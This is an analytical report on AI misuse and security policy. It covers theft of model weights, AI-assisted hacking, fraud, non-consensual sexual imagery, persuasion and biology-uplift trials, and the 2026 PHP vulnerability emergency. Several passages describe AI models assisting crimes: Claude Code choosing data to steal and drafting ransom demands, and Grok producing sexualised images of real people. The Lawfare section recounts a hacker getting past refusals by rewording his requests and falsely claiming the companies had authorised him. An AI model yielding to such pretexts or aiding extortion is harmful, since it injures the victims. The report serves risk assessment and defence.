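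An army can also adopt AI quickly by cutting the time people spend checking its output. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news outlet, cited intelligence officers who said a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, a mediocre system did great harm because of the rules for using it, which a test of the software alone would not have revealed.

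### Stealing the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the most detailed public study of how a state might steal a frontier model. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states' highest-priority operations. They judged that no developer could yet reach the top level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

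When Anthropic adopted stricter security for its newest models in May 2025, its standard did not aim to protect against states that specifically target the company. A determined intelligence service should therefore be able to steal a frontier model, though the theft might take a long time and risk exposure.

Most publicly confirmed thefts involve designs. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking confidential files on the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was setting up a business in China. The theft of model weights might never become public, because the owner still has the original and the thief has good reason to keep quiet.

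The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat because large files take longer to copy. At 100 megabits per second, a 1.4-terabyte file takes about 31 hours. If a developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the same copy takes about 130 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. An insider who carries the weights out on a storage drive avoids this limit.

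A stolen model also loses its advantage as others catch up. If an open-weight model will match it in four to seven months, a state might decide to wait instead of stealing it. The incentive to steal is greater when a model is far above the trend, as Mythos was in April 2026, and it will grow if Chinese developers stop publishing their best models. Export controls also increase it, since a state short of chips gains more by stealing a finished model than by trying to train one.

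### How capabilities pass from states to others

Governments pass some capabilities on deliberately. The surveillance deals and the American export packages give allies and customers tools they would have struggled to build themselves. A seller that hosts the model or controls its updates keeps some influence, but it can't easily control whom the buyer watches.

AI capabilities can also spread through hackers who work both for a state and for themselves. Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a private Chinese company, showed it breaking into foreign governments' systems for Chinese security agencies. American prosecutors later alleged that it also hacked on its own initiative and offered the stolen data to different agencies. British investigators say Russian intelligence gave similar tasks to the criminal group Evil Corp. If a state gives such hackers a capable model, it can't be sure they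 will use it only for state work. North Korea hardly needs intermediaries, because its own operatives commit fraud for the government. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that some of them had used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies, and that they seemed unable to do the work without it.

Leaks can spread a state's tools further than any sale, as the theft of American hacking tools showed before current AI. A model built for an intelligence agency would be at least as useful as those tools to whoever obtained it, because it could adapt to new targets after developers fixed the software flaws it first exploited.

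Open release reaches the most people. China's government promotes the open models that Chinese companies publish, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but it has no more control over the copies than the companies do. A ministry in Jakarta, a ransomware gang and the US National Security Agency can all download the same files.

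## How much harm these systems add

Nobody can see how a ransomware gang that uses GLM-5.3 would have managed without AI, so the harm added by its use is hard to measure. Researchers can make this kind of comparison in a controlled trial by randomly giving AI to some volunteers but not others. They have run such trials on persuasion, biology and, on a small scale, fraud. Most of the public evidence on criminal hacking comes from incident reports, which describe real crimes but have no comparison group. The companies that write these reports usually sell AI or security services.

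### Six hundred firewalls

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls (devices that guard the entrance to a network) in over 55 countries. Amazon's incident report, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the campaign, write software and choose the next step inside victims' networks. In several organisations, the attacker copied the complete database of logins. The attacker also targeted backup systems, which is often preparation for ransomware.

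The firewalls had weak passwords and no second login check, and Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls' software. The attacker mostly failed against better-protected targets and moved on. The AI services gave technically accurate instructions, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan, or work out why an attempt had failed.

Amazon's researchers concluded that a campaign of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. Criminals were using automated tools to guess weak passwords long before chatbots existed. The report gives no figure for losses, and some of the firewalls belonged to the same organisation, so there were fewer victims than devices. Amazon learned so much about this attacker because the attacker had left plans and victims' data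 on a publicly accessible server. A more careful criminal using the same AI services would be much harder to study.

Anthropic described a more damaging case in August 2025. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data unless the organisations paid. Claude helped decide which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom and drafted the demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. Anthropic's account doesn't establish how much, if anything, the victims paid or how many of them the criminal could have attacked without Claude.

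Both criminals used hosted models, so the providers' safeguards and monitoring didn't prevent the crimes. Neither criminal needed a model as capable as Mythos.

### A stronger model in the same hands

Amazon's attacker was bad at turning software flaws into working attacks, the skill in which Mythos Preview improved most on earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests, most of which measure this skill, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

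It is less clear how much Mythos improved on earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's Project Glasswing was offering up to $100 million worth of model use at the time, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main practical advantage here may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

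The harm a stronger model adds therefore depends on the target. It adds little against a firewall with a weak password, because a cheap model is good enough. It could add a lot against the updated systems that defeated Amazon's attacker. Two OpenAI models have already completed AISI's simulated attack on a well-protected company, and if criminals get models that capable, their lack of skill will limit them less. The damage will then depend partly on how quickly organisations fix newly discovered flaws, as they had to during "Black October".

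### Fraud

Fraud requires much less ability. In 2024, Fredrik Heiding and his colleagues sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. About 12% of recipients clicked the link in a generic message, compared with 54% for messages that human experts had tailored to each person and 54% for messages that AI had researched and written without human help. The AI could do the experts' work for far less money. The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. The experiment was small, and clicking a link is only one step towards losing money.

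In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints of internet crime that involved AI, with reported losses of about $893 million, roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime. The real total may be much higher, because many victims never complain and some don't realise that a voice on the phone was artificial. But the figure can also overstate the harm that AI added, since a human caller might have taken some of the same money.

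Some larger estimates have weaker support. In 2024, the consultancy Deloitte forecast that generative AI could help push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. The forecast started from $12.3 billion of losses in 2023, most of which had nothing to do with AI, so the $40 billion does not measure AI's share. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that scams with financial links to sellers of AI tools took $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for other scams. AI may have made those scams more profitable, but large, successful operations can also afford more tools.

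In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. Crimes of that size are rare. Most of the added harm probably comes from many smaller frauds in which AI replaces a scriptwriter, a translator or a caller, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many there are.

### Sexual images of real people

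The harm AI adds is much easier to see with sexual imagery. Making a convincing fake nude once took editing skill and a lot of time. Someone with a phone and a photograph of a classmate can now make one in seconds. As early as September 2023, the research company Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors in one month to 34 websites that offered this service.

The largest known episode began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and Grok published the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images. It counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it didn't establish how many showed a real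 person who hadn't consented. The New York Times estimated more conservatively that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

In January, Grok's developer, xAI, limited image generation on X to paying users, then said it would stop the chatbot from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. These changes didn't affect image models that people had already downloaded, or websites that exist to sell fake nudes.

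Other evidence suggests that this harm reaches well beyond one website. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and about one in 17 said that someone had made a fake nude of them. Such surveys miss victims who won't say so or don't know. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

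Fraud and sexual imagery are the clearest mass harms from cheap, ordinary AI systems. The people responsible didn't need a frontier model, so delaying the next one wouldn't have protected their victims.

### Persuasion

Some of the best experimental evidence is on persuasion, though it measures influence rather than harm. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. The researchers, several of them at AISI and Oxford, fixed their plans in advance.

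In the main experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. A later experiment included professional canvassers from a fundraising company.

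| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at telling when a persuader was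 giving them false information, so someone who wants to spread lies loses little persuasiveness by leaving the facts unchecked.

In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the canvassers' small effect is uncertain.

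Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

A campaign would also struggle to recreate the study conditions. The participants were taking a survey, and most people won't spend 14 minutes discussing immigration policy with a stranger's chatbot. A scammer who has already got someone talking doesn't have this problem, and the victim needs to stay persuaded for only a few minutes to send money. So these results may matter more for fraud than for elections. They also came from commercially available models, including some from 2025, so the ability to persuade had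 already spread when the researchers measured it.

### Novices in a laboratory

Nobody has publicly shown that AI helped someone carry out a biological attack, so the evidence comes from tests and forecasts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest laboratory trial so far. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus common in gene therapy.

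The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with misuse filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

Too few people in either group succeeded for this result to show that AI was useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. The tasks turned out to be harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

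After seeing the low success rates, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. In this estimate, AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so it could have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. But people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

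AI helps novices much more with computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts also attempted. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of virology troubleshooting, experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

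A common explanation for the difference between desk and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by repeating an experiment. If that is the main obstacle, a better chatbot won't remove it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied participants' conversations from the trial and found that the models' frequent incorrect advice was another explanation. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Novices can't easily recognise such answers, but 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

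Another group at SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit behind the virology test, wants people to stop relying on tacit knowledge as a defence. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But very few participants, with or without AI, completed all the core tasks, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

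The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Newer models should help more if bad advice held participants back, but they may not if the problem was clumsy technique. Only another laboratory trial can settle this, and none of similar size seems to have reported results for 2026 models.

A smaller trial from November 2026 doesn't fill the gap. The developer Reflection compared its own model, Beam, with Kimi K3 by asking novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledges that the sample was small and that one participant's result differed greatly from the others. The result is therefore too uncertain to rule out such help. Comparing two models is a suitable way to study marginal risk, but it provides much less evidence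 of how far either model improves on a search engine. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### What experts expect

Forecasters have tried to use such test results to estimate the risk of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that human activity would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under various assumptions about AI.

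| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. That is the extra 1.2 percentage points multiplied by 100,000 deaths, the toll of the smallest epidemic that meets the definition.

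The safeguards in the last row were closed weights for frontier models, protection against tricks that get round a model's refusals, and laws requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove almost all the added risk. They are not yet fully in place. Anyone can download Kimi K3, and the American screening policy covers only laboratories with federal money. The combined estimate doesn't separate the effect of closed weights from that of screening, so advocates of restriction and advocates of preparation can both cite it.

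Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A later survey gives reason to doubt that the risk is therefore now 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and experts after o3 had passed the test, and their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants, and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, people seem to find a high test score more alarming when it is hypothetical.

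The second survey was mainly meant to test whether people could predict the results of the Hong trial. Respondents expected 27% of the participants with AI to complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median prediction of 40%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 respondents who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The group's median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would put the risk at about 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI.

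The experts disagreed widely around these medians. In the first round of the second survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The estimates are also opinions about an event with almost no precedent. They are most useful for showing which evidence would change experts' minds, and Parry and colleagues found that a laboratory trial would.

### Many users or one capable user

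The total harm from AI-assisted fraud and sexual imagery grows roughly in proportion to the number of people who use AI for them. If twice as many people make fake nudes, there will be about twice as many victims, even if the software doesn't improve. Harm from low-skilled hacking grows in much the same way as long as poorly protected targets remain. Harm from persuasion depends on the number of conversations, so one organisation with a large budget can do as much as thousands of separate users.

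A catastrophic biological attack is different because a single success could cause most of the harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that people who want to commit such an attack rarely have the expertise. Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries that AI will give that expertise to many malicious but otherwise average people. Whether he is right depends on how likely each of these people is to succeed.

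In an invented example, nine novices and one trained biologist make independent attempts. Each novice has a 0.1% chance of success, and the biologist has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 21%. If AI doubles every novice's chance, this overall chance rises by less than one percentage point. If AI instead raises only the biologist's chance, from 20% to 30%, the overall chance rises by about ten points. Novices would account for most of the risk only if there were far more of them or if AI made them nearly competent.

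Serious cyberattacks fall between these cases. Thousands of unskilled criminals can do a lot of damage to badly protected organisations, but an attack on a well-defended power grid depends on the best attacker and the best available model. State espionage is more like the attack on the grid, since a few skilled teams do most of the important work.

The trials have mostly tested novices, who may not be the greatest concern in biology. In its safety assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctoral-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise when they used AI, compared with 0.37 when they had only the internet, and that even the best plans weren't fully workable. This result comes from the model's developer and covers only a written task. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained biologists.

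## Whether delay helps defenders more than attackers

A delay protects people only if defenders get more out of the extra time than attackers do. Much depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, given what each spends. If AI cut the cost of finding a flaw in a bank's software by 90% but the cost of repairing one by only half, it would favour the attackers.

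The balance can change as people use a technology more. In 2019, the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more, the advantage can go to attackers at first and to defenders later. As an illustration, suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability $p$, independently of each other. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

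$$100 \times p(1-p)$$

If both sides search lightly and $p$ is 0.1, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. When $p$ is 0.5 the number rises to 25, and at 0.9 it falls back to 9 because the defender has found nearly all the flaws.

This result depends on defenders repairing every flaw they find. If only half of the repairs reach the computers that need them, the expected number becomes $100 \times p(1-p/2)$, which gives 9.5, 37.5 and 49.5 flaws for the same three levels of effort. More searching then keeps helping the attacker. So better AI tools for finding flaws may help or harm defenders, depending on how quickly people install repairs.

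### Who a restriction delays

Commey starts from the premise that withholding an AI model delays only those who can't get a substitute. The analysis covers several routes to a capability and also applies to states. Skilled attackers, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, may steal a model, buy access through a reseller or train their own on its outputs. A small water company has few of these options.

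In Commey's baseline case, skilled attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year and ordinary defenders at a rate of 0.70. Their average waits are therefore about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey gives later years less weight, using a discount rate $\rho$ of 0.35. A group that finds substitutes at rate $\lambda$ then has the capability for this share of the discounted future:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}$$

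The share is 73% for attackers and 67% for defenders. It always rises with $\lambda$, so withholding a model gives attackers an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

Releasing the model gives both groups access, and the slower group gains more. After one year of restriction, the attackers would have a 61% chance of having found a substitute and the defenders a 50% chance. Release raises each group's chance of access to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders.

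This alone doesn't justify release. The calculation leaves out opportunistic attackers, such as a teenager who would download a free model but never steal one. They have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the whole capability at once. Attackers may also get more use out of the same model. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps attackers more because the model is five times as useful to them. Also, nobody can recall the copies if release turns out to be a mistake.

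Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for chosen defenders followed by open release in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came out best in 33.4% of cases and permanent control in 32.3%.

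### The race inside a window

The policy of giving chosen defenders a model before everyone else creates what Commey calls a defender-first window. It succeeds only if those defenders put working protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Suppose defenders deploy protection at rate $m$ per year, attackers find substitutes at rate $s$, and the window lasts $t$ years. The chance of success is

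$$\frac{m}{m+s}\left(1-e^{-(m+s)t}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that the defenders finish before the attackers. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

| Defenders' rate $m$ | Attackers' rate $s$ | Window $t$ | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (two years on average) | 4 (three months) | 1 year | 0.11 |
| 2.5 (about five months) | 0.95 (about 13 months) | 1 year | 0.70 |
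| 2.5 | 0.95 | 4 months | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 2 years | 0.72 |
| 5 (about two and a half months) | 0.95 | 1 year | 0.84 |

In the first case, defenders would succeed only one time in nine even if the window never closed, because the attackers are much faster. In the second case, doubling the window from one year to two adds two percentage points to the defenders' chance of success, while doubling their speed adds 14. So once a window is long enough for most of the race to finish, spending money on faster repairs helps defenders more than another year of secrecy.

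All of these rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. AISI's lag of four to seven months shouldn't be used as the attackers' average wait in the formula, because it only compares release dates. A spy agency might steal the earlier model within a week, while a small criminal group might need months to get the later one working. The formula also assumes that attackers are equally likely to find a substitute in any month, but the chance probably jumps when a strong open model appears.

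### Chosen defenders first

Three real efforts have tried to give defenders this kind of head start, and the public evidence on them is uneven.

Microsoft was among the organisations that got early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April 2026. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in its September update, about ten times its normal monthly number, and more than 1,400 in October. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #84* reports that Claude apparently helped find many of the October flaws.

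This is good evidence that AI can find flaws at a large software company faster than people did before. It is weaker evidence about Glasswing, because Microsoft could also use Claude models on general sale. The counts don't show how long each repair took or how many customers installed it. They also overstate the danger the repairs removed. By late October, the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws that year to its list of flaws known to be exploited, while Microsoft had recorded more than 4,000.

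Two of OpenAI's programmes provide access, which makes them hard to link to particular repairs. One is trusted access for vetted defenders, and the other is Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a $1 billion pledge of subsidised tools.

The result of OpenAI's third programme, Patch the Planet, is easier to measure. OpenAI started it in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits to help secure open-source software. One of its partners, the Californian security firm Calif, found a critical flaw in the programming language PHP on August 11. PHP's developers released a fix on October 21, 71 days later.

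The third effort, Gold Eagle, is a clearinghouse that the White House announced on July 14, 2026. It receives reports of flaws found using AI, checks and ranks them, and passes them to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It could prevent many organisations from investigating the same flaw separately. According to Commey, the announcement said that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking reports but gave no repair times, so the announcement doesn't show whether the clearinghouse makes anyone safer.

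### The argument that limits are moot

Uren, writing for Lawfare in June 2026, argued that open-weight models have made it pointless to limit access to AI that can hack. His main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker often gave vague instructions and let Claude work out the details. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He got past refusals by wording his requests less aggressively and insisting that the companies had authorised his work.

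Uren thinks the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model he could run himself. Uren concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, and he calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

He is probably right about routine hacking. But the man in Addis Ababa used hosted models, so his case is better evidence that their safeguards were weak than that an open model would have worked as well. Uren also concedes that attackers can't simply ask an open model to run a whole campaign, and that these models mostly speed up experts' work. A limit on the newest models could still give defenders a head start in finding unknown flaws, even if it does little to stop attackers from exploiting known ones. The events of October tested this possibility.

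### Black October

After several serious disclosures within a few days in October 2026, people online began calling the month "Black October". Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) pointed out that the label covers very different events, and that a newly disclosed flaw doesn't mean anyone has exploited it.

The Indian company eMudhra generated eight secret keys so badly that one of them was the number 4. Anyone who worked out such a key could have impersonated almost any website. GitLab, which makes a tool for software developers, fixed a flaw that affected 12 years of releases, and Oracle fixed a serious flaw in the programming language Java. AI probably helped find the GitLab and Java flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, while eMudhra said only that someone had "possibly" used AI to find the keys.

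PHP runs on about 70% of websites whose server language is known. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) describes two critical flaws in PHP that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The project urged all users to update immediately and warned that the other measures it suggested would not make a server safe.

AI's role is clearer in the PHP case. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that pays some of the language's developers, had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 but hadn't found a way to exploit it or settled on a fix. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that Calif began checking PHP with OpenAI's tools on July 30, at the foundation's request, and had a practical attack within two weeks. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found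 both flaws independently.

Tom's Hardware raises the possibility that the flaws were effectively harmless until AI made them exploitable, which would mean the friendly researchers created the emergency. But if two teams could find the flaws within months of each other, a hostile team could have found them too. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fix came out. The attackers may have discovered the flaw themselves or heard about it from someone who had advance notice.

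The secret began to leak on October 20, when the flaws' official reference numbers appeared on an online forum. The PHP project brought its release forward by a day. About half an hour after the project announced the change, Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. The next morning, the software supplier Chainguard released its repaired version more than six hours early, which let attackers study it while most users still had no repair. *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), a Japanese report by Mynavi News, takes this sequence from the foundation's own account. The US National Security Agency told website owners to install the repair immediately or go offline until they could, and several European government websites shut down.

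### Whether attacks followed

The network company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the fix came out, hundreds of thousands within two hours of disclosure, and eventually millions. Researchers at first found no successful break-ins, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026).

The first confirmed break-ins came on October 23 and 24. The security firm Dream found that attackers had taken control of 25 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and had entered a network affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto's researchers confirmed the findings, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reported. Dream thinks the attackers were linked to China but didn't name a group.

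The attackers also seem to have used AI. Dream found installations of Anthropic's Claude Code and hacking tools set up to work with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. This partly supports Uren, since open models were apparently good enough to help once people knew about the flaw. But it doesn't show how much the models contributed, and these attackers had clearly prepared carefully.

A more destructive campaign began on October 30, mainly against Israeli organisations. Attackers entered through Check Point security equipment, installed a backdoor and erased data on servers. Check Point had released a patch about a week earlier, according to Network Security Magazine's *Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Check Point Gateways to Deploy TSGA Backdoor* (2026).

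These attacks are serious but far fewer than many people expected from the number of vulnerable servers. One reason is that the flaws are hard to exploit. An attack has to match the exact version of the software, and even the well-prepared group that Dream studied succeeded in only about 10% of attempts, according to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*. Many website owners were therefore safe for a while whether or not they had installed the patch. They can't count on this next time, because AI agents may be good at the patient work of adapting an attack to many versions of a program.

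### How quickly repairs arrived

Responders coped best where one organisation could update everyone's software. Google's Chrome browser blocked the bad certificates within two hours of the eMudhra disclosure, and Mozilla blocked them in under three. Hackaday expects other software that relies on such certificates to remain a problem for much longer. No single organisation can update every copy of PHP, and its fix spread slowly.

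| Days after Calif's discovery | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | August 11 | Calif finds a practical attack |
| 67 | About October 17 | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 70 | October 20 | Information begins to leak |
| 71 | October 21 | The PHP project releases the repair |
| 73 | October 23 | Attackers begin breaking into Palo Alto firewalls |
| 80 | October 30 | Palo Alto's last scheduled repairs are due, and the Check Point attacks begin |
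| 100 | November 19 | More than half of about 50 million exposed servers still lack the repair |

The last figure comes from the research company Censys, as reported in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). The true share may be somewhat lower because scans can miss fixes that suppliers have added to older versions.

Defenders knew about the flaw for about two months before the first recorded attempt to exploit it. But website owners couldn't use that time, because publishing the repair would also have revealed the flaw. The defenders who matter most in Commey's formula had therefore deployed nothing by the end of that time. The two months still gave the PHP team time to write and test the repair, and Linux suppliers time to prepare their own versions. Without this work, the leak would have been far more dangerous.

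Slow installation also matters to whether developers should release models immediately. In Commey's baseline case, immediate open release with safeguards is better than giving defenders early access only if defenders can use the model to build working protection sooner than skilled attackers can use it to build attacks. In October, attackers were using the PHP flaws two days after the fix came out, and millions of servers still lacked it four weeks later. Learning to use a new AI model is different from installing a software update, but defenders would probably be slower than attackers at that too. The PHP case therefore gives some support to early access for defenders, provided someone helps them use it.

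Much of the delay had little to do with AI. When the emergency began, 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The PHP team made emergency patches for three of these versions, but owners still had to install them. Many firewalls and industrial machines also contain PHP, and their owners have to wait for the manufacturer to patch them. Palo Alto released most of its patches within about a week, but some weren't due until October 29 or 30, according to IT-Administrator's German report *PHP2Shell erreicht Palo-Alto-Firewalls* (2026). To take full control of those firewalls, the attackers also used a Linux flaw that researchers had disclosed in May, more than five months earlier.

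### Who should hear first

After the PHP emergency, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for the next one. The software's maintainers first confirm the flaw and build a repair, using AI models to look for ways around it. They then warn a few affected organisations, such as hosting companies that can test protections and security firms that can write filters to block attacks. Governments come next, then a wider circle of suppliers and operators. Finally, the public gets the repair, and the responders help people install it.

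Filters are valuable because a large network company can protect many websites at once without waiting for each owner. But each additional recipient of an early warning could leak it. If each independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200. OpenAI would choose recipients by their protective role, how much time they need and whether they can keep a secret, and would leave the final decision to the software's maintainers. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI is still asking how to weigh the benefit of warning more recipients against the risk of leaks.

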